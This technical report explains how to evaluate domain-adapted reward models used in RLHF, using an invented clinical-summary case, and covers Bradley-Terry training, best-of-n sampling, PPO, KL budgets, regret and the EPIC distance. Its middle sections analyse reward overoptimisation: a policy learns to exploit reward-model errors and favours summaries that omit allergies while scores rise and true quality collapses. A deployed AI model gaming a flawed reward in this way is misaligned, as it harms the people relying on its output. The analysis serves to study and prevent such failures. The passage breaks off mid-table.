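# Judging domain-adapted reward models by the policies they produce rather than by held-out label accuracy

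## Reward models, new conditions and two ways of grading them

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output, or a step in a control task, and stands in for expert judgement. It is mainly used to train a policy, such as a language model that writes summaries or a controller that runs a heater. A policy maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is normally the whole reply. Training makes the replies that the reward model scores highly more probable, so errors in the reward model can lead the policy to behave badly.

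Engineers learn the reward from people because in many tasks nobody can write it down. For a thermostat, the rule is simple, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. No comparable rule exists for a good summary, although an expert can usually tell which of two summaries is better. Expert judgements cost money, and teams often have them for one kind of material but need the reward model for another. After adapting the reward model to the new material, they usually grade it by its accuracy on held-out expert labels. They want a good policy, though, and a reward model that does well on the labels can still produce a poor one, mainly because training leads the policy to write text unlike anything in the labelled set.

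### Learning scores from experts

Suppose (the case is invented) that a company sells a summarising tool to newspapers. Its editors have compared 20,000 pairs of summaries of news articles and marked the better one in each pair. The company takes an ordinary language model, swaps the final layer for one that outputs a single number, and trains it until the marked summaries tend to get the higher numbers. The link between the numbers and the editors' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

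P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two summaries. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted chance that an editor prefers A is about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the editor's choice. If the editor chose A, the loss is 0.20. If the editor chose B, it is 1.70, and the next update raises B's score relative to A's.

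The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 also give 82%. Because the editors always compare two summaries of the same article, the model could add a different constant to each article's scores without changing its loss. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and two reward models with quite different scores may predict identical preferences.

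In some tasks, each output can be labelled a success or a failure. A robot either got the block into the box or did not, and a summary of a patient's record either lists every drug or leaves one out. What Lambert calls an outcome reward model trains on these labels one output at a time. Its formula is nearly the same as the Bradley-Terry model's, but it uses the output's own score instead of the difference between two scores, so a score of 1.5 means an 82% chance of success and a score of zero means even odds. Labellers don't have to find a pair for each output, but the labels don't record how good a success is. Two summaries that both list every drug get the same label, however badly one of them reads. A team can also pair a success with a failure and train a Bradley-Terry model on the pair.

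### Source and target conditions

The company now wins a contract to summarize a hospital's clinical notes. It has 50,000 notes with machine-written summaries and no labels, and it can afford to have doctors compare perhaps 200 pairs of summaries. The company collected its labels on news summaries, which are the source conditions, and will use the reward model on clinical notes, which are the target conditions. Domain adaptation means any method that uses target data, labelled or not, to make a source-trained model work on the target.

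*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses this setup for policies, with preference labels in the source domain and only prompts and responses in the target. It lists three things that may shift: style, topic, and the implicit criteria behind the preferences. Unlabelled target data can reveal a shift in style or topic, but not a shift in criteria. For example, a model can learn from unlabelled clinical notes that they are full of abbreviations. It can't learn from them, however many it sees, that a doctor may forgive clumsy prose but not a missing allergy, where the editors would have leaned the other way.

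There are four main ways to adapt the reward model, and teams can combine them.

Importance weighting keeps the old labels but weights each one by how much more common that kind of example is in the target than in the source. If drug doses turn up in 2% of the news pairs and 40% of the clinical ones, a news pair that mentions doses gets a weight of 20. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to a shift that training itself causes. It weights each labelled pair by how much more likely the current policy is to produce it than the original policy was, and refits the reward model after each policy update. Anyone with both language models can compute that ratio easily. The hospital case would need an estimate, and weighting can't help with kinds of note that have no counterpart in the news data.

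Another approach trains a network to produce similar internal representations (the lists of numbers it computes from its input) for source and target data, so that the part that assigns the score receives similar inputs from both. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) attaches two small heads to one language model, a critic and a reward head. The critic learns to separate source from target, and the difference between its average scores on the two domains is an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The language model learns to reduce that difference while the reward head learns the source preferences.

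Pseudo-labels are a model's judgements that a team treats as expert labels. The company could have its news-trained reward model label pairs of clinical summaries, perhaps keep only the confident cases, and retrain on the result. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) study a related method in which a small model labels data for a larger one. The small model labels only source data and they use no target examples, so their experiments test how well a reward model transfers to a new domain without adaptation.

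The most direct remedy is to collect a few new labels and fine-tune on them. *GRAM* (2025) fine-tunes a general-purpose reward model on 3,000 comparisons of summaries and reports that it performs about as well as a model trained on 92,000. The evidence is accuracy on test sets for the same task.

Of the four, only new labels can show the company that doctors want something different from editors. Wu and Choudhury's theory illustrates this limitation of the other three. They prove that the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus (K/2) × W, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of data and K limits how steeply the reward model's scores can change. The proof assumes one true reward for both conditions, so it covers a change of style or topic but not a change in people's views of what makes a summary good. Also, the proof bounds only disagreement over pairs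 of outputs, not how good a policy will be.

### Turning scores into a policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The company draws n summaries of a note, scores them all and keeps the top one. If n is 16, the hospital reads only the highest-scoring of every 16 summaries, so it is in effect using a different policy, one that produces more of what the reward model favours.

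Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, and a standard algorithm for it is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The policy writes a batch of summaries, the reward model scores them, and another network, the value function, predicts those scores. The update makes summaries that score above the prediction more probable and those that score below it less probable. PPO also clips the update. With a clip of 0.2, a batch stops raising a good summary's probability once it reaches 1.2 times what it was when the policy wrote the summary. The policy then writes a new batch, and the cycle may repeat thousands of times.

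Many small training steps can still move a policy far from where it started. The usual measure of how far is the KL divergence between the new policy P and the starting policy Q, the sum over all outputs of P × log(P/Q). It is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy wrote long and short summaries equally often and the trained one writes long ones 90% of the time, the divergence over that one choice is about 0.37. (Measured in the other direction it is 0.51, so it is not strictly a distance, though people in the field call it one.) Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point, and Lambert describes researchers as working out how to use a "KL budget".

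KL divergence is a gauge of optimisation pressure, meaning how far a policy has moved from its starting point to raise the reward model's score. Best-of-n sampling also has a KL divergence, although it involves no training. When no two outputs tie, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. According to Lambert, PPO generally reaches a much higher divergence.

### Held-out accuracy and policy outcome

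One way for the company to evaluate its adapted reward model is to measure held-out accuracy, the share of unseen labelled comparisons in which the model ranks the preferred output higher. If the doctors compared 200 pairs that were not used in training, and the model ranks 150 of them the same way, its accuracy is 75%, against 50% for guessing. The estimate is less precise when there are fewer labels. With 200 pairs, sampling error alone is about six points either way, so an adaptation method that raises measured accuracy from 75% to 78% may not have improved the model.

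It also matters where the test pairs come from. Le and colleagues point out that accuracy on held-out source data shows whether the model learned the source preferences, while accuracy on target data shows whether what it learned is still useful when prompts and response styles change. They call raw accuracy "necessary but insufficient" because a gain on one kind of data can hide a loss on another, but the transfer scores they propose instead are still differences between accuracies. Wu and Choudhury likewise report accuracy for three of their four kinds of transfer and correlation with human ratings for the fourth.

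The other grade is the policy outcome, which is the true reward, human rating or success rate that a policy achieves after someone has optimised it against the reward model. The true reward expresses what people want. The designers of a simulated task know it exactly, but nobody knows it for clinical summaries, so the company would have to ask doctors to rate the new policy's summaries.

Regret puts the policy outcome on a scale. It is the true reward lost by optimising the reward model instead of the true reward. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define a normalised version for language models, which compares only policies within the same KL limit of the starting point:

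regret = (best − achieved) / (best − worst)

Each term is an average true reward. If doctors would rate the best policy within the limit at 6 out of 10 and the worst at 2, and the policy trained on the adapted reward model gets 5, its regret is 0.25. Nobody can search every policy within the limit, so Wen and colleagues train once against the reward model and once against the true reward, with identical settings, and divide the first run's gain in true reward by the second's. If the starting policy had a rating of 4 and training on the true reward reached 6, the ratio is (5 − 4)/(6 − 4), or 0.5. They call it the normalised drop ratio, and despite the name, a higher value is better.

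Held-out accuracy measures how often the company's reward model agrees with doctors about existing summaries. The policy outcome shows whether training on that reward model, with that optimiser and for that long, will give the hospital better summaries. The hospital cares about the policy outcome, but researchers in the field usually report accuracy.

Teams have good reasons to grade reward models by held-out label accuracy. Wen and colleagues describe accuracy as "straightforward and widely adopted", and computing it takes a single pass over the test pairs. The same model and pairs give the same figure each time, and teams can compare their figures on a shared benchmark. Training a policy takes far more compute. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a PPO run for every policy model but one took 32 NVIDIA H800 GPUs about 48 hours, or about 1,500 GPU-hours.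 Random seeds and learning rates can change the result noticeably, so a careful team would do several runs. At that rate, three runs for each of four candidate reward models would take more than 18,000 GPU-hours.

Policy outcomes are also harder to interpret. If the hospital's summaries are bad, the reward model may have misjudged them or the PPO run may have gone wrong. Wen and colleagues list this as a second drawback, besides cost. Their ratio reduces the problem because the run against the true reward uses the same optimiser and settings. But it requires a true reward, and since they had none, they used another reward model in its place. The hospital can't do this. Its doctors can label 200 pairs once, and the company can reuse them to test every reward model it builds, but each newly trained policy writes new summaries that someone has to rate from scratch.

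## Why accuracy on target labels can miss what a policy exploits

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a set of comparisons, so a figure of 75% depends on the set as well as on the model. The hospital case involves three sets of summaries. The source pairs are the editors' news summaries. The labelled target pairs are the doctors' 200 pairs of clinical summaries, which the company's model wrote before it was trained on the reward model. The policy's outputs are the clinical summaries the model writes after that training, and they may look quite different from the labelled ones. Domain-adaptation theory links the source pairs to the labelled target pairs, but the hospital gets the policy's outputs.

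### What the domain-adaptation bound covers

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard guarantee for a model that moves from source to target. It concerns classifiers, functions that answer yes or no. A reward model acts as one when it compares two summaries, with the answer yes if A scores higher than B, and its error is then one minus its accuracy. For every classifier h in a class H,

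target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The quantity d is the HΔH-divergence. Half of it is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source examples and how often it disagrees on target examples. Estimating d requires no labels, so the company could use its 50,000 clinical notes. The term λ is the sum of the source error and target error of h*, the classifier in H that minimizes that sum.

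The bound follows from adding three inequalities. On the target, h's error rate is at most h*'s error rate plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. They disagree at most ½ d more often on the target than on the source. On the source, their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. With a hypothetical source error of 0.20, ½ d of 0.04 and λ of 0.06, target accuracy is at least 70%.

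The term λ is large when doctors and editors disagree about many of the same pairs, and unlabelled notes can't reveal this difference in criteria. The bound also includes a term for the error in estimating d from samples, which grows with the VC dimension of H (the largest number of examples that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way). With 50,000 examples from each domain and a VC dimension of only 1,000, this term is about 2.7, although an error rate can't exceed 1. For neural networks, the bound can therefore suggest what helps, but it doesn't give a usable number.

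Even as a guide, accuracy on target labels covers only a target distribution that doesn't change. One example from Ben-David and colleagues is a spam filter that moves from one group of users to a new user. The filter doesn't write the new user's email, whereas a reward model in effect decides which summaries the policy will write.

The bound still holds if the policy's outputs are treated as the target, because it is true of any two distributions. But nobody can estimate the divergence until the policy exists, the divergence changes with each update, and λ now includes errors on summaries that no doctor has seen. The bound would also cover only how well the reward model ranks the new policy's summaries against one another. If they all omit the patient's allergies, the reward model may rank them perfectly even though the policy is worse than the one it replaced.

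In one case there is a simple formula for how the policy's outputs depend on the reward model. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence, and finds the exact optimum. Then

new probability of an output = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where r is the output's score and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, a summary that scores one point above another becomes 7.4 times more likely relative to it. So if the reward model gives an undeserved point to summaries with bold headings, the policy will write far more of them, and a reward model with a different fault would produce a different excess. A company that grades four candidate reward models on the same 200 pairs is using one set of summaries to predict results on four others. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses policies of this tilted form, and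 judges a reward model by the true reward that the resulting policy earns, "not merely prediction risk under the reference distribution".

### How much optimisation can magnify an error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, relate a reward model's error on its training data to its error on the policy's outputs. When scores and true rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the policy's average score and its average true reward is at most C × √L. L is the mean squared difference between scores and true rewards on the reward model's training data. C measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from that data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each output's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. C equals 1 if the two distributions match.

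C is at most the product of two factors, one for the shift in prompts and one for the shift in the policy. If the prompts differed only in how often they involve drug doses (2% in the news material, 40% in the clinical material), the prompt factor would be 2.9. For best-of-n sampling without ties, the policy factor is n/√(2n − 1) (calculated for this report), which is 2.9 at n = 16 and 11.3 at n = 256. With both the prompt shift and best-of-16 sampling, the bound on the gap is 8.3 times √L.

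Domain adaptation reduces the prompt factor. If the doctors label a representative sample of notes and the company trains on those labels, the prompt factor falls to 1 and stays there. The policy factor starts at 1 and rises with optimisation pressure, however well the company has adapted the reward model from news to medicine. This is why the off-policy correction method described earlier recalculates its weights after each policy update.

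The bound also has limits. L compares scores with the true reward, which, as Tang and colleagues note, nobody can normally observe from pairwise labels, so even a precise accuracy figure doesn't supply L. If the policy writes something that never occurs in the training data, C is infinite. And because the bound is an upper bound, the damage may be much smaller, depending on what kind of errors the reward model makes. Two invented cases show how wide the range is.

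### Errors that behave like random noise

The mild case is one that Wen and colleagues analyse. The score is the true reward plus noise, r = r* + z. Both parts are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_r and σ, and the noise has nothing to do with the true reward. Draw two summaries at random. The chance that the reward model ranks them correctly is

accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ [1/(σ_r √π)] e^(−x²/(4σ_r²)) Φ(−x/(√2 σ)) dx

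Here x is the gap in true reward between the two summaries. The part before Φ measures how common a gap of that size is, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is the chance that noise reverses the gap.

Wen and colleagues solve the integral numerically, but it has a closed form, derived here. Divide the true gap by √2 σ_r and the noise gap by √2 σ. The two results are independent standard normal variables, so if one plots them as a point on a plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely. The reward model is wrong when the true gap is positive and the total is negative, or the other way round. These two cases fill two opposite wedges of the plane, each with an angle of arccos(ρ), where ρ = σ_r/√(σ_r² + σ²) is the correlation between the score and the true reward. The wedges' share of the full circle is arccos(ρ)/π. Therefore

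accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

If the company now uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling, a summary's true reward lies on average ρ² times as far above the mean as its score does. The scores are 1/ρ times as spread out as the true rewards, so the expected gain in true reward is ρ times the gain from selecting on the true reward itself. A policy trained to the optimum under a fixed KL limit also gets ρ times the gain it would get by optimizing the true reward.

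At 75% accuracy, ρ is 0.71, so selection keeps about 71% of the possible gain. If doctors would rate the starting policy's summaries at 4 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of one point, best-of-16 on the doctors' own ratings would raise the average to 5.8, and best-of-16 on the reward model would raise it to 5.2. The reward model's own scores would rise by 2.5 points, twice the real gain. (The "degree of overoptimisation" that Wen and colleagues calculate is the true gain divided by the apparent gain, which equals ρ², or one half here.) An adaptation method that raises accuracy from 75% to 78% raises the share of the possible gain kept from 71% to 77%.

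If all of a reward model's errors were independent noise, its accuracy would determine the outcome, and nobody would need to train a policy to evaluate it. More optimization pressure would always help, though by less and less. Wen and colleagues tested this with best-of-n sampling on reward models that they had trained with different shares of deliberately flipped labels, using one model as the stand-in for the true reward and the rest as candidates. When the stand-in was the model trained on unflipped labels, the true reward hardly dropped as the KL divergence grew. When it was a model trained with 15% of labels flipped, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every candidate, even though the accuracies were similar. Independent noise can't cause that drop, so at least some of the errors were of another kind.

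### One bad summary in a hundred

Accuracy can mislead badly. Suppose that one clinical summary in 100 omits the patient's allergies, and doctors rate such summaries 0. The reward model, which learned to favour brevity from news editors, gives these summaries its highest scores but ranks all the others exactly as the doctors would.

A random pair goes wrong only if it contains exactly one of the bad summaries, which happens 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of the time, or just under 2%. So the reward model's accuracy is about 98%, and under independent noise that figure would promise 99.8% of the possible gain. But best-of-n picks a bad summary whenever there is at least one among the n, with probability 1 − 0.99^n. With the other summaries averaging 4 as before, the doctors' ratings come out like this:

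| n | Chance that the pick omits the allergies | Average rating by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.0 |
| 8 | 8% | 5.0 |
| 16 | 15% | 4.9 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.3 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.5 |

The true reward improves at first, because light selection mostly picks better ordinary summaries, and then collapses. Researchers call it overoptimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. A reward model with independent noise and the same 98% accuracy would reach 6.8 at n = 256.

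Reinforcement learning can fail in the same way. A policy that writes only summaries without allergies, in the same relative proportions as before, has a KL divergence of log 100 ≈ 4.6 from the starting policy, so any larger KL budget permits it. Tang and colleagues' bound does indicate the risk here. On a scale from 0 to 1, √L is 0.1. At n = 16 the bound allows a gap of 0.29 between score and true reward, and the actual gap is 0.15. At n = 256 it allows 1.13, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 1, and the actual gap is 0.92.

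The doctors' 200 pairs would contain about four of these errors. Someone who read those four might notice the pattern, but accuracy would also be 98% if the reward model had instead misjudged four pairs of nearly equal summaries. Rarer faults may not show up at all. If one summary in 1,000 omits the allergies, there is a 67% chance that none of the 200 pairs contains such a summary and the reward model scores 100%. Best-of-256 would still pick one that omits them 23% of the time.

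### What a count of wrong rankings leaves out

Accuracy gives every wrongly ranked pair the same weight, whether the doctors thought the two summaries nearly equal or thought one of them dangerous. It also ignores how large the reward model's scores are when the ranking is right. Take three summaries that deserve 6, 5 and 0, and that the starting policy writes equally often. One reward model scores them 6, 5 and 0, and another scores them 6, 5 and 4.9. Both have 100% accuracy. If training follows the tilting formula with β = 1, the policy trained on the accurate scores writes the worst summary 0.2% of the time, and the other policy writes it 20% of the time. Their average true rewards are 5.7 and 4.6. For best-of-n sampling only the order matters, so the two reward models would do equally well. (Reward distances such as EPIC compare the sizes of rewards as well as their order.)

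Where the reward model's errors fall on the scoring scale also matters. Early in training, the policy stops producing low-scoring summaries, and after that the reward model mostly has to tell good summaries from very good ones. A test set of ordinary pairs contains few such comparisons.

The problem can become extreme if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Formally, for every positive t, the chance of an error larger than x, multiplied by e^(tx), goes to infinity as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty gives no protection against such errors. If the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that average score within the limit.

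The proof constructs a policy that produces outputs with extreme scores slightly more often, as these invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the original policy. Errors above a million occur once in 10^18 outputs. Producing them once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.15 could raise the average by at most 0.55. The true reward barely changes, since the policy writes almost everything as it did before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.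 No held-out test set of a realistic size would contain a one-in-a-billion output.

They also proved a more hopeful result. If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. They then searched for the highest-scoring strings and found that writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be a problem for these two models, though the evidence concerns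 scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

Light-tailed error is not enough, because the hopeful result also requires the error to be independent of the true reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. In their counterexample, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, and adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. By this report's rough calculation, it ranks about 70% of random pairs correctly. With independent noise, that accuracy would keep 59% of the possible gain. In this example, the gain goes to zero as selection gets stricter, because nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive noise.

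### Errors that do no harm, and errors that help

Some reward model errors make no difference to the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) works out which errors matter when a policy learns by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. The theory assumes a single prompt and a linear softmax policy, in which each output has a fixed list of features and its probability depends on a weighted sum of them. It also assumes that each update uses the exact gradient of the average score instead of an estimate from samples, and it treats training as continuous, so time corresponds to the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

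If the outputs share no features, the quantity that determines an output's probability, its logit, changes at the rate

(probability of the output) × (its score − the policy's average score)

Training makes an output less likely when it scores below the average. So if the average is above 1, scoring an output 1 when it deserves 0, or the reverse, generally does no harm unless the output deserves the top score. Accuracy counts these harmless errors in full, and Shang and colleagues use this result to build a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize many of them.

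The rate also contains the output's own probability, so errors on outputs that the starting policy rarely produces have little effect. Their Proposition 2 makes this precise. Suppose the reward model is wrong only on a certain set of outputs, by at most Δ, and let B be the length of the longest feature list, treated as a vector. Then the policy trained on the reward model stays within a distance ε of the policy trained on the true reward until time T, provided that the starting policy produces the set with a probability of at most

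2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T))

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event. The permitted starting probability of the faulty outputs shrinks exponentially with training time. With B = 1, Δ = 2 (the largest possible error on the −1 to 1 scale) and ε = 0.05, that probability must be below about one in 440,000 for a run of length T = 1.

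The guarantee is consistent with the missing allergies, where a fault in 1% of summaries ruined the result, because it covers a fault that common only up to T = 0.16. It is also very conservative. In the simplest version of the case, there are two outputs, an ordinary one with a score of 0 and a bad one that deserves −1 but scores +1, and the bad one starts at a probability of 1%. Solving the equation for these two outputs (also a calculation made for this report) shows that the two policies stay within 0.05 of each other until about T = 43. The probability of the bad output then rises quickly, reaching 50% at T = 54. If it starts at one in 10,000, it reaches 50% at about T = 5,000.

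So a rare fault is harmless for a while, and the rarer it is, the longer it stays harmless. The same is true in best-of-n sampling, where a fault in one summary in 10,000 affects only 2.5% of picks at n = 256. A fault that is harmless in a short run with a tight KL limit may cause harm in a longer one.

Real language models complicate this. They never write one particular 200-word summary 1% of the time, but they can show a pattern, such as leaving out the allergies, 1% of the time. Shang and colleagues' general formula has an extra term for shared features, through which a high score for one output also raises the logits of similar outputs. If all the summaries without allergies share a feature, their probabilities grow together as if they were a single output, even though each summary is extremely unlikely.

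Some reward model errors speed up learning. Suppose the true reward is 1 for an excellent output, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for everything else, and the starting policy is much more likely to write the mediocre output than the excellent one. Trained on the true reward, the policy soon writes the mediocre output almost every time, and the excellent one appears so rarely that progress nearly stops. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output −1, the policy moves directly to the excellent one. Shang and colleagues confirm this in small simulations with exactly these rewards, and prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent output is rare enough at the start. The proven relative advantage is modest. If the excellent output's starting probability is p, training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of 1/p with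 the wrong one. Ignoring constants, the ratio is about 3 when p is one in a million.

Errors that look minor in a ranking can also do harm through the same mechanism. A bad output with a middling score can slow the policy's progress toward the best output if the bad one starts out more common, even though the reward model ranks the best one higher. The missing allergies are the more familiar kind of harmful error, in which a bad output scores above the best one and the policy ends up writing it.

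To check whether stalling happens in a real language model, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to follow two instructions at once, such as beginning the reply with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a full point only if both were followed. When the starting model was much more likely to follow one instruction than the other, it could learn only the easier one with half-points but both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally likely, both rewards tended to work. In some exceptions, the model learned both instructions quickly with half-points and failed with the stricter reward, so a large gap in starting probability does not by itself show which reward will work better.

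## The EPIC distance: comparing reward functions without training a policy

Held-out accuracy uses only the order of two scores. Someone who knows the true reward, such as the designer of a simulated task, can compare its values directly with the reward model's over a chosen set of situations. But two reward functions can give very different values and still lead to the same best policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) identifies which differences don't matter and defines a distance that ignores them, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC ranges from 0 to 1 and can be computed without training a policy.

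Most earlier work judged a learned reward by training a policy on it. Gleave and colleagues see the same two drawbacks in this method as Wen and colleagues do, and add that a bad reward can pass the test. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the reward model has learned the order A, C, B. In the original conditions the policy goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If A is unavailable in the new conditions, the policy trained on the same reward model goes to C, the worst of the three.

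### Changes that leave the best policy alone

In a control task, a reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each transition from situation s to situation s′ through action a. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is usually a little below 1, for example 0.99.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy stays the best. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which adds

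γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward, where the potential Φ is any function that assigns a value to a situation. Take a heater with a target of 20 degrees, and let Φ be minus the number of degrees from the target. Warming the room from 15 to 16 degrees earns an extra 0.99 × (−4) + 5 = 1.04, while staying at 15 earns an extra 0.05. The controller gets a hint at every step that it is going the right way. Over a whole run, however, the extra rewards add up to −Φ of the starting situation, because each Φ(s′) cancels against the Φ(s) of the next step. If the room starts at 15 degrees, the total is 5 whatever the controller does, so shaping can't change which controller is best. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = c/(γ − 1) everywhere.

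Gleave and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies for any starting situation and any dynamics, including both the source and target conditions. This definition can't be much broader, because Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that any other addition to the reward produces an entirely different set of best policies for some reward and some environment.

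The guarantee concerns the best policy, though, and training often produces a policy that is far from the best. With a KL penalty of strength β, doubling the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β, so two rewards that EPIC treats as identical can produce quite different policies from the same training recipe.

### The canonical form and the Pearson distance

EPIC first puts each reward function into a standard form that removes any shaping. The formula is

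C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ make up the transition, and E averages over a random action A and random states S and S′, all drawn independently. Suppose someone has shaped R with a potential Φ, which adds an unwanted γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R(s, a, s′). The term −R(s, A, S′) subtracts the average reward for leaving s, which contains −Φ(s), so it cancels the −Φ(s). The term γR(s′, A, S′) adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, which contains −γΦ(s′), so it cancels the γΦ(s′). Both steps leave constants that involve the average of Φ, and the last term, −γR(S, A, S′), removes them. It also removes any constant added to the whole reward.

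The averages include transitions that may be physically impossible, since S′ need not be reachable from s. Gleave and colleagues accept this because a transition that can't happen in training may become possible in deployment. But a learned reward must then score inputs unlike its training data, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that its values there are inaccurate. An exact calculation needs every transition, which restricts it to small environments, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025). Gleave and colleagues therefore estimate the averages from samples. Their standard setting pairs 32,768 transitions with 32,768 random draws, which requires about a billion reward evaluations.

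The second step compares the two canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ over a set of transitions, the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The correlation doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive constant, so the distance ignores scale as well as shaping. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The distance also obeys the triangle inequality, which Gleave and colleagues suggest using when the true reward takes a lot of resources to query. A benchmark's builders can construct a stand-in within ε of the true reward once and reuse it. Any reward model's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the stand-in plus ε.

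Because EPIC ignores the environment's dynamics, it can distinguish rewards that have the same best policy in one environment but different ones in another. In a 3 × 3 grid world, two hand-written rewards named Path and Cliff have an EPIC distance of 0.27, even though their best policies are the same when every move goes where the agent intends. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff detours along the top row, taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. A researcher who trained policies only in the reliable version could conclude that the rewards are equivalent.

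Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC against two simpler baseline distances of their own. One correlates episode returns, and the other uses gradient descent to look for the reward that is equivalent to the first and closest to the second. In a task where a point moves along a line, they compared a reward for being at the origin with a shaped version of the same reward. The EPIC distance between the two was less than 0.001. The return correlation gave 0.56, because episodes started in different places and shaping changes the return by an amount that depends on the start. The search gave 0.58 because it didn't find the closest equivalent. For 25 comparisons in this task, a low-precision EPIC run took 17 seconds, while training policies with three seeds took more than four hours.

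### One prompt and one reply

For a language model that reads a prompt and writes a single reply, s is the prompt, a is the reply and nothing follows. With no later step, γ is 0, and two of the three averages disappear:

C(R)(prompt, reply) = R(prompt, reply) − average score of replies to that prompt

So the canonical form only subtracts each prompt's average score. This removes the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. (The definition draws A without regard to s. A summary of one patient's notes is no reply to another's, so in practice an evaluator has to sample replies to each prompt separately.)

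EPIC detects faults that accuracy misses because it uses the size of the scores. In the earlier case of the missing allergies, the reward model's accuracy was 98%, which would correspond to an EPIC distance of 0.03 if the errors came from independent noise. If the reward model instead gives the faulty summaries 10 out of 10 and matches the doctors' ratings on all the others, the distance is 0.44, because the rare errors are so large. The reward model that scored three summaries 6, 5 and 4.9 when they deserved 6, 5 and 0 had perfect accuracy, but its EPIC distance is 0.39.

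However, the distance also has a blind spot, because it is an average over all the replies. Suppose three replies to one prompt have true scores 0, 1 and 2, and two reward models score them as follows.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Pairs ranked correctly | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 |

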